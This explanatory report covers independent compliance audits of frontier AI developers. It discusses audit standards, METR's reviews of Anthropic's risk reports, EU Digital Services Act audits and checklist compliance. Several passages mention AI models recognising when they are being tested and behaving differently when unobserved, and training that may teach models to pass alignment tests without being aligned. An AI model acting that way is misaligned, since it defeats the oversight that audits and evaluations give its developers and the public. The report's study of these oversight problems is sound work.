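# Trust-but-verify audits for AI: how compliance audits are designed and where they fail

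## What a compliance audit is, and the case for using it on AI

A compliance audit is an independent check of a stated claim against a rule or benchmark fixed in advance. It ends in a written conclusion for people who could not do the checking themselves. Accounting firms audit company accounts this way, and other auditors check factory conditions, food safety, pollution and computer security. Researchers, governments and some AI companies now want similar checks on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Six technology companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House. In this kind of oversight, often called "trust, but verify", a company makes a claim about its own safety and an outsider with access to its records tests it.

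### The parts of an audit

Accountants have the most detailed definition. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), in its *International Framework for Assurance Engagements*, lists five elements: three separate parties, a subject to examine, suitable criteria, enough evidence of good enough quality, and a written report. The parties are the audited company, the auditor, and the people who rely on the report, such as investors. The audited company may also rely on the report, but it cannot be the only one that does. Two of the parties can belong to the same organisation. For example, the accountants' institute ICAEW counts it as a three-party arrangement when a board wants assurance about its own managers' work.

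A criterion is the rule or benchmark for judging the claim. The IAASB wants it to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different auditors who apply it in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent answers. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. The auditor must also be free to choose its own procedures. If the client and the outsider agree on the procedures beforehand and the outsider reports only factual findings, without a conclusion, the IAASB does not treat the work as an audit. A proper audit gives readers assurance, which is the degree of confidence that its conclusion justifies. A clean result is a conclusion that reports no significant failure to meet the criterion.

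Applying this to AI requires three more terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the state of the art. A safety framework is an AI company's own published rules on which dangers trigger which safeguards. Typically, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the company first tests whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it trains the model further or releases it.

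The third term is the risk report, a company's written argument about how dangerous its AI systems are at a given date. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is much longer, at 186 pages by the count of a LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. It covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research (AI systems speeding up the development of further AI), and misalignment, meaning models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. The misalignment part makes eight numbered claims, beginning with "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities",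 and then lists limitations.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) as part of a wider assessment for which it had unusually deep access to Anthropic. The table compares this review with an ordinary financial audit.

| Part | Company accounts | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report |
|---|---|---|
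| Claim | The accounts fairly present last year's finances | Catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for the models of 15 July 2026 |
| Criterion | International Financial Reporting Standards | Anthropic's early warning threshold |
| Evidence | Bank confirmations, invoices, stock counts | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Conclusion | No material misstatement | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
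| Audited company | The company | Anthropic |
| Auditor | An accounting firm | METR |
| People who rely on the report | Investors, lenders | Governments, customers, the public |

The AI column is a simplification. A threshold can serve as a criterion, but "low" risk probably cannot under the IAASB's terms. METR's view about the threshold therefore resembles an audit finding, while its agreement that the overall risk was low is closer to an expert opinion. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds, and the August report lists an updated one for automated AI research among the changes since the previous risk report.

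### Inspection, certification, evaluation and red-teaming

People use "audit" loosely for several related activities. In an inspection, someone visits a site or examines an object and records what is there. An auditor may rely on inspections, such as counting the stock in a warehouse, but the audit's conclusion concerns the whole claim. In certification, a body issues a certificate or mark that the company can show to buyers, usually after an audit or a test. Brundage and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, as a sign that companies will voluntarily pay for certification when buyers avoid uncertified products.

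A model evaluation measures something about an AI system and does not need a pass mark. According to the Frontier Model Forum, typical evaluations test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research on its own. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles, that score is only a measurement unless someone decided beforehand what score would be too high. In red-teaming, also called adversarial testing, testers look for ways around a model's safeguards using tricks that a malicious user might try. They work without a fixed list, which lets them find weaknesses that a list would miss.

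The Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's assessment and testing independently, both of which can supply an audit with evidence. To confirm an assessment, an outsider might rerun the developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring, especially if a model scored just below a danger threshold. It might also check whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles, or trace the reasoning from the test results to the decision to release. An outsider testing independently uses its own methods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to this second approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR made its own assessment of the misalignment risk from the AI agents that these companies use internally.

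Accountants make a similar distinction. In an attestation engagement, the company does the measuring and the auditor checks it, while in a direct engagement the auditor does the measuring. Either can be a full audit if the criterion stays fixed, but they catch different errors. A reviewer who reads about a company's methods will miss bugs that appear only when the tests run, and will see how a safeguard is meant to work, which may differ from how it behaves under stress. Fresh tests can expose dangers that nobody inside the company thought to look for, but outside methods vary in quality, and their results are hard to compare with the company's. The Forum also describes outsiders who provide expertise or extra staff for a developer's internal testing. This work may be valuable, but it is consulting rather than auditing if only the developer sees the result.

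### Four test cases

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. To produce one, an accounting firm examines the supplier's security controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, describes an "examination" as work in which the accountant gathers enough evidence to reach reasonable assurance about whether the subject meets the criteria. A SOC 2 examination therefore meets every part of the definition of an audit. But it covers only security controls, so an AI company could earn a clean SOC 2 report while selling a model that gives good advice on making nerve agents.

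Government tests of AI models before release are evaluations rather than audits. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have run such tests, sometimes with access to internal documents or to a model's written reasoning. They measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but they do not certify it against a pass mark set in advance. The tests would become audits if the government, or the developer in its own safety framework, set a pass mark first and the testing body reported whether the model met it.

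An outside review of a risk report is harder to classify as an audit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked a claim by Anthropic for METR and published their conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, which an accountant would regard as weak evidence for Anthropic's own claim. They called their review "relatively lightweight", and the terms let Anthropic veto publication, though it made no redactions. Brundage and colleagues still count METR's earlier review of the pilot report among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Three of their 48 co-authors work at METR. It seems fair to call such a review an audit of the company's argument, but a much weaker check on the facts behind it.

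A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests, does not meet the definition of an audit, because the author and the subject are the same company. It can still be useful as a set of claims that an auditor could check. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three of the most detailed system cards from spring 2025 to see which parts of their testing methods developers disclose and which they leave out.

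### The proverb and the treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at the White House on 8 December 1987. In *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Reagan (1987) quoted what he called an old Russian maxim, "trust, but verify". The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Earlier agreements had relied on satellites and other remote sensing. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the INF Treaty was the first between the two countries to add intrusive checks on the ground.

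The *INF Treaty* (U.S. State Department, 1987) required each side to declare the number, location and technical characteristics of its missiles and launchers, and to update the data every six months. The Los Angeles Times reported that the last obstacle before the signing was a missing Soviet photograph of an SS-20 missile. In 1988, inspectors visited the declared sites to compare the lists with what was there. They could also return at short notice, watch the missiles being destroyed, and confirm that bases declared closed had closed.

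Factories posed a harder problem because a permitted missile could resemble a banned one. The Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk, near the Urals, and planned to keep assembling the permitted SS-25 there. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, but the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 in the SS-25. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the solution. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the gates around the clock, with the right to do so for up to 13 years. They could not enter the plant, but they weighed, measured and scanned any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. Soviet inspectors had a matching post outside a rocket-motor factory in Magna,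 Utah. The two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles in all.

These inspections differed from commercial audits in most ways. In a commercial audit, the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and the people who rely on the report have no part in the arrangement. The Americans at Votkinsk worked for the government that would rely on their findings, and that government had strong reason to want violations found. Each superpower also had inspectors on the other's soil, so either could respond to obstruction by obstructing the other's inspectors. The inspectors could check for violations without entering the factory by looking for a 20-centimetre difference in a piece of metal, but nobody has found a comparable measurement for whether an AI model is dangerous.

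Inspection rights, however, lasted only thirteen years, until 2001. The treaty itself lapsed in August 2019, after the United States withdrew. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) records that the United States cited Russian noncompliance as a key reason for withdrawing.

### The case for auditing AI companies

The obvious alternative to outside audits is to let AI companies check their own work, which has advantages. Their staff know the systems best, can test a model while its design is still open to change, and don't have to negotiate access to trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, holds that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Brundage and colleagues, who make the fullest general case for frontier AI auditing, agree that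 companies must keep doing internal work but object to relying on it alone. Developers compete on capability and speed while deciding whether their own products are too risky to release, which pressures safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Even in honest teams, close colleagues tend to suppress doubts and explain away warnings.

Publishing more would help only up to a point. Some details are secret for good reason, such as how a model might assist a chemical attack or which weaknesses would help criminals break its safeguards. Most readers could not interpret these details anyway. An auditor can study the confidential material and publish only the conclusion. Financial auditors and security testers already work this way. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire and retain enough specialists or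 keep up with the technology, and they would rather not concentrate all oversight of AI in one institution. The state would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones.

Proponents also argue for audits on commercial grounds. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless rival, yet both can make the same claims in their advertising, so the market rewards carelessness. If audits made the difference visible, customers and insurers could act on it. This would require wide participation, because when only some companies submit to audits, the careful ones bear an extra cost that the others avoid.

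There is little direct evidence so far for auditing AI. Government tests in Britain and America found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is encouraging, but those tests were evaluations rather than audits. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Much of the case therefore rests on other industries, where the evidence is mixed. Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX crashes as a warning about manufacturers certifying their own work, but they also cite Enron and Wirecard, both of which had outside auditors. The comparison supports outside checking mainly when it is done under particular conditions.

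### The argument in seven premises

For a clean result to give outsiders good reason to believe that an AI company is operating safely, roughly the following has to be true:

1. The standard captures what safety needs. A SOC 2 report fails here, since its criteria do not cover a model's dangerous abilities.
2. Meeting the standard on paper means meeting it in fact. A company might have a written procedure for shutting down a dangerous model that nobody has ever practised.
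3. The auditor sees enough to tell the difference.
4. A clean result supports a strong conclusion, and one that lasts. Companies change their AI systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.
5. The auditor reports truthfully, including when the audited company pays the bill or controls future access.
6. The company and its model behave the same when nobody is watching. Accounting has no parallel for the model's half of this, because a ledger cannot recognise an audit. Some AI models can tell when they are under test, and Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that this may be more common than the company believes.
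7. A bad finding leads to action by someone with the power to act, whether the company, its customers, its insurers or a regulator.

Brundage and colleagues do not argue that all of this holds today. They call for meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them, and they want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They think the two highest of their assurance levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

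Since the conclusion needs all seven premises, modest doubts about each one add up. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 48% (0.9^7). The premises are surely not independent, since an auditor too close to its client, for example, may also settle for poor access. When failures cluster like this, the chance that all seven premises are true is higher than 48%, but the figure still gives some idea of how much a clean result depends on.

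A bad audit result depends on fewer assumptions than a clean one. If an auditor catches a company breaking its own safety framework, the finding is valid even if the framework is incomplete, the auditor saw only half the records, and the model behaved unusually well that week. The prospect of being caught may also lead a company to fix problems before the auditor arrives. For that to happen, the company must expect the auditor to see enough and report honestly, and a bad finding to have consequences. This deterrent effect is possible even if a clean result doesn't prove very much.

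## Standards: what an AI company can be audited against

A clean audit result is meaningful evidence of safety only if the standard covers what makes AI systems dangerous. Most standards that an auditor could apply to an AI company today deal with how the company runs itself or which safeguards it has, and very few limit what the model does.

### Management systems, controls and measured limits

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international management-system standard, published in 2023, that sets requirements for how organisations that build or use AI run themselves. An organisation needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, a procedure for assessing risks, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. It decides for itself how much risk to accept, so two developers could both hold the certificate while one released a model that the other would have kept back. A certificate therefore shows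 that a company was running a system for finding and treating risks when the auditor looked, but not how dangerous any particular model is.

SOC 2 is a control standard. A control is a policy, procedure or technical measure for reducing a risk, such as cancelling the passwords of staff who leave. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, which makes it better evidence of how well an AI developer protects its customers' data. Neither type of report assesses what the model tells its users.

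AIUC-1 is also mostly a control standard, but it adds adversarial testing of the product itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for AI, developed it for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its controls cover risks such as data leaks and harmful outputs. A pass means that a particular agent had the required safeguards and got through the tests, but the underlying model might behave differently without those safeguards or in another company's product.

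A performance standard sets a measured limit on behaviour and lets the company choose how to meet it, as exhaust limits do for cars. An AI version might allow a model to give usable answers to at most 1% of a fixed set of requests for help with weapons. A pass would give outsiders evidence about the model itself, at least for requests like those in the set. Frontier AI has hardly any such standards. The nearest equivalents are the capability thresholds in safety frameworks, but many of those describe a dangerous ability without quantifying it.

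### Standards that companies write for themselves

The large advantage of safety frameworks over the general standards is that they address the dangers people worry about most in frontier models. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The drawback is that the audited company writes the criterion, interprets it and can rewrite it. A weak framework is also easier to comply with than a demanding one.

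For this reason, Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptably low. The first premise is about adequacy, so even a perfect compliance review cannot show whether it is true.

Some clauses are also too loose to break. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which the company could comply with even if it consulted no one. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI called its own risk thresholds "speculative". Homewood and colleagues would replace optional clauses with if-then commitments, which name the event that triggers a duty. For instance, a company might promise to consult two outside biologists whenever a model scores above a stated level on a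 biology test.

Still, a self-written standard is useful in one respect. When a company breaks a rule that it wrote and advertised, it has a much harder time arguing that the rule was ignorant or impractical than if someone else had imposed it.

### How a compliance review could work

Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42 have committed to commissioning outside reviews of compliance with their frameworks. Homewood and colleagues discuss how to run such reviews. They prefer the word "review" because they associate "audit" with legal duties, but this report uses "audit" for any review that ends in a reported conclusion about a fixed framework.

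No existing type of firm is well suited to reviewing an AI company's compliance. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to do compliance work and handle confidential information, but Homewood and colleagues rate their AI expertise as low. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier models well but had never done a compliance review when their paper appeared. Consultancies, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors each lack something too. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour pairing an accounting firm with an evaluator or other experts, although sharing responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable for a mistake.

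They sort the evidence into four tiers. Take a promise to withdraw a model if it turns out to be dangerous:

- Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, shows who has the authority to withdraw it.
- Procedural evidence, such as an internal manual, shows the steps that person should follow.
- Operational evidence, such as an interview with the engineer on night duty, shows whether staff know the steps.
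- Technical evidence, such as a live drill, shows whether the model really goes offline.

Each tier gives more assurance than the one before, but takes more time and exposes more confidential information. The cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues describe uses structural evidence alone, so it would not reveal whether a procedure exists only on paper.

After a review, the company can publish nothing, only a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report. Even the most thorough of the three packages that Homewood and colleagues propose gives the public only a summary and shares the details privately with selected parties. Under that package, the company would delay certain actions, such as a release, until it complied in key areas, while under the cheapest package a bad finding would not delay anything.

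Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because people work more carefully when they expect an audit and partly because staff sometimes tell an outsider what they haven't told their managers. Reviews would also reassure people inside the company, including directors who rarely see the safety work, and people outside it, including rival developers. Some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors release, so credible evidence that a competitor is being careful could reduce the pressure to rush.

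One drawback is the security risk, since a reviewer who learns a developer's weak points can leak or exploit them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also take money and management time, which burdens small companies most. A reviewer may wrongly pass a company, perhaps to keep a client, or wrongly fail one. Employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation or lawsuits. Where the commitments are vague, the review may amount to box-ticking.

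Nearly all the evidence for these benefits and drawbacks comes from accounting, cybersecurity and other older fields, so they are reasonable predictions for frontier AI. METR, one of the candidate reviewers, employs one of the paper's 14 authors.

### Turning "adequate safeguards" into a test

An auditor facing a vague promise can grade it as it stands or first translate it into something easier to check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They translate the objective of keeping the safety case accurate after release into five yes-or-no controls: two designated monitors, an escalation procedure for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release. Different auditors would probably agree on whether a company had all five, but a company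 that did could still be relying on a safety case that new evidence had overturned.

A framework might promise "adequate safeguards" against the use of a model for biological weapons. The table shows two possible translations of this promise, with invented numbers.

| Version | Criterion | What the auditor can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Safeguards are adequate | Whether the company's reasoning is persuasive | Auditors may disagree about "adequate" |
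| Controls | A filter screens every conversation, and a trained person reads each alert within 24 hours | Whether the filter was on and staff met the deadline | Whether the filter catches dangerous requests |
| Performance | Ten biologists, with 40 hours each, extract full answers to no more than 2 of 50 set questions | Whether the safeguards held in that test | Other questions, and attackers with more time or better tricks |

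The performance version is the most informative about the model, but it is much narrower than the original promise of "adequate safeguards", which covered every route to a weapon, including routes nobody had thought of. The test covers 50 questions and weights them equally, even though one answer might be far more useful to an attacker than the other 49 together. The limit of two successful extractions also has no basis in biology.

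The performance version still requires someone to judge what is "adequate", but whoever writes the test now does this before the audit begins, instead of the auditor doing it during the audit. Two auditors would now reach similar answers, but if the company writes the test, it makes the most important decision in its own audit.

Standardised risk scenarios are an alternative that keeps more of the original meaning. The European think tank interface recommended them for audits of online platforms, where it objected to numerical benchmarks for the probability and severity of risks. For AI, a scenario might describe a trained biologist with a month to spare and access to a university laboratory, and the auditor would assess how far the model would get that person. The auditor would have to consider the whole chain of events, which would leave more room for disagreement.

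### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how much trouble even a numerical criterion can cause. When METR reviewed the company's previous risk report, from February 2026, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. An internal staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument concentrated on full automation, since AI that greatly sped up AI research without fully automating it could also contribute to the danger.

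By August the argument had turned to how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the figures from METR's review. Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version of the report, which was less firm. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

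METR agreed that the risk was low but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. The two organisations therefore largely agreed on the underlying facts but differed over how to report an estimate almost exactly at the threshold.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but the difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), indicates the size of that uncertainty, although it measured something slightly different, namely how fast Anthropic's models were improving, whatever the cause. By Brinsa's account, most of the METR team thought the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's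 version of a composite benchmark score, the rate had risen by a factor of about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

The definition of "faster" matters even more. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, so the company speeds up much less. Task-based tests don't settle the question either. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to tell them apart.

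A factor of two is a reliable criterion in the accountants' sense only if the standard also says whose work must speed up, compared with what period, and by which measurement. The standard also needs a rule for borderline results. An early warning is meant to prompt action before the danger is certain, so there is a good case for treating "plausibly crossed" as "crossed". If Anthropic had written that rule into the threshold, METR's finding would have settled whether it had been crossed.

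### What auditors did with a broad law

The European Union already has auditors check technology companies against broad duties. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission an independent audit every year. The duties range from simple ones, such as having a contact point for the authorities, to open-ended ones, such as having "adequate safeguards". Article 35, for example, requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to children.

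In the first round, at the end of 2024, the auditors did little to make these duties more specific. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY, auditing Facebook, copied the text of the law into its report as the criterion and added "management's definition" of unclear words where one existed. Facebook, for instance, defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, barred it from interpreting the law, so in practice EY was checking whether Meta complied with Meta's own interpretation.

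This approach can miss real problems. The Act gives users the right to a feed not based on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this option on after users chose it. EY did not raise the issue because, according to Holznagel, it had never worked out what an effective choice would require. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. A similar disclaimer in an AI developer's audit would exclude most of what matters.

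The auditors gave no opinion on some duties. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. EY explained that the European Commission was investigating the platform and might find contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act and points out that the gaps were where an audit would have been most useful. By contrast, when the consulting firm FTI audited X, it examined the platform's risk assessments despite an open investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence of a robust process. FTI also applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions and disclosed the benchmark, which shows that an auditor can set a concrete standard for a phrase like "clear, plain, intelligible" language.

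In the second round of audits, the share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has some interest in reporting steady improvement. Its figures for particular duties are more informative than these averages.

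| Duty, second round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a contact point for authorities (Art. 11.1) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to their report of illegal content, and how to appeal (Art. 16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Take effective measures against systemic risks (Art. 35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The duty to answer people promptly is definite enough to audit, and platforms often failed it. The duty to reduce systemic risks is arguably the most important of the three, yet auditors seldom found a platform in breach of it. They mostly added comments or gave no conclusion. KPMG says there were many comments because the risk provisions can be read broadly and subjectively. Auditors probably find few breaches of vague duties partly because such breaches are hard to prove.

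The overall opinions were even harder to interpret, and comparing them would tell a reader very little about which platform was safer. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reported that every platform except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion in the first round. In the second round, 19 of 23 did. X received no negative opinion on any single duty, but its auditor gave a negative opinion overall because of the number of Commission investigations. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

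More specific official guidance has helped. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which KPMG expected to become the main benchmark for that duty. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round most companies measured themselves against the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive users to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and, although the law itself is vague about the duty to protect minors, rated the company non-compliant with it for the second year running.

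Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents show only how the companies perform against the risks that the law describes, not whether they keep users safe. Broad duties can still support specific findings when someone is willing to interpret them. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements, including tactics such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had stayed largely the same through four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding, but it concerns the duties to assess and reduce risks, on which Facebook's auditor had given no opinion in the first round.

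The same system will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore need a yearly audit of how ChatGPT meets these duties, and its auditor will have to decide what counts as an effective measure against systemic risk for a chatbot.

### Does auditing come too early?

Platform auditors could draw on years of experience with content moderation and age checks. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that nothing similar exists for the risk that humans lose control of AI. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), she accepts that outsiders can usefully verify companies' commitments and audit their safety policies, but worries that this work depends on a science of measurement that nobody has developed yet.

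Companies' statements about loss of control are, in her words, "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. The methods are also unsettled. Developers report how their models score on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Forecasts are weak even over a few months, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce much more capable systems. Auditors can't fix these problems by being diligent. For example, confirming that a model scored 99% on an alignment test doesn't help much if nobody knows what the test measures.

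Cotra would put producing evidence ahead of verification. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Competing developers could then copy safety methods that worked. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could help decide what a standard should require. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She expects shared technical standards to be necessary eventually, but thinks people first need to know what companies are doing now and how well it works.

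Audits can start with narrow claims. An auditor doesn't need a theory of machine motives to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised before a release, whether the responsible manager saw the results, or whether a safety filter was on throughout July. These checks involve records and computer systems, and auditors have long experience with both. A developer that fails these simple checks also gives outsiders a reason to doubt its more ambitious claims.

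Early audits can also improve the standards. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every commitment too vague to assess, so that the company can tighten it in the next version. Even the weak first round of DSA audits made internal benchmarks public, including Facebook's 72 hours, so critics could dispute them. METR's two reviews of Anthropic partly fit this pattern. In the first, METR objected to an argument that overlooked acceleration, and in the second, it could dispute a figure for acceleration. The published record doesn't establish that the first review caused the change.

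## Checklist compliance: passing the audit without being safe

A company can satisfy every item in a good standard and still be unsafe. Suppose an AI developer's safety framework requires a committee to approve each new model before release. The committee meets and votes, and an auditor who asks for the minutes will find the vote accurately recorded. But the members received a 200-page test report an hour before the meeting, and none of them read it.

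This is checklist compliance, in which the company meets the audited items on paper without achieving what the standard is for. In fraud, the records are false, as when someone writes up a meeting that never took place. In gaming, behaviour changes under observation, as it would if the committee studied its reports only in the month of the audit. Here the minutes are true and the committee behaves the same way all year, so neither a check for forgery nor a surprise visit would find a problem. The auditor would have to find out whether the approval reflected real scrutiny, but the framework requires only that the committee gave it. This can happen without anyone planning it, since the members may just have been busy.

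### How the paperwork separates from the work

Auditors may have to defend their conclusions to a regulator or a court, so they reasonably prefer evidence that a second auditor could inspect, such as a signed form, to careful judgement, which is hard to document. The company learns which documents the auditor accepts and puts people in charge of producing them, often in a compliance department separate from the engineers. If the engineers later shorten their tests to meet a new deadline, the compliance staff go on collecting the same form. The form still accurately records that a test took place, but it is weaker evidence that the test was any good, and an audit of the forms would not reveal the change.

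*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) described this separation in general terms, as one between an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and procedures) and its day-to-day work. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because the outside world expects to see them, rather than to coordinate complicated work, as the usual theory held. A company with a safety department looks responsible and can defend itself against claims of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer.

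But following the expected rules closely often gets in the way of the work. Organisations that need both to appear to follow the rules and to get the work done therefore let their practice diverge from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap, so people inside the organisation tend to avoid inspection and rely on what the paper calls a "logic of confidence and good faith".

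Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1999) that even an outside audit can reassure the public while uncovering little about the work being audited. Auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Auditors could seldom judge surgery or teaching directly, so they examined the systems that hospitals and universities used to control their own quality. The book's subtitle, "Rituals of Verification", refers to audits of this kind. The management-system standards now available to AI companies lend themselves to the same approach.

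Power also saw an opposite danger, colonisation, in which the audit changes the work for the worse. At an AI company, safety researchers might spend their week preparing evidence for auditors instead of looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet.

Both accounts are stronger on explanation than on measurement. Meyer and Rowan drew on earlier research finding that organisations often broke their own rules or left decisions unimplemented, but they did not test their own propositions. Power (2000), in *The audit society – second thoughts*, conceded that many of his claims needed more empirical support, and that showing the audit explosion was not just a British phenomenon would take more research. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, remarked that Power's terms had spread unusually widely for an academic paper about audit, into journalism as well as the social sciences. Power's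 account was also weak on how the effects persist, and in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) he offered his later work on audit trails as an answer. Neither this literature nor individual cases can establish how often audits fail in this way, but the cases do show what such a failure looks like.

### The Ali Enterprises fire

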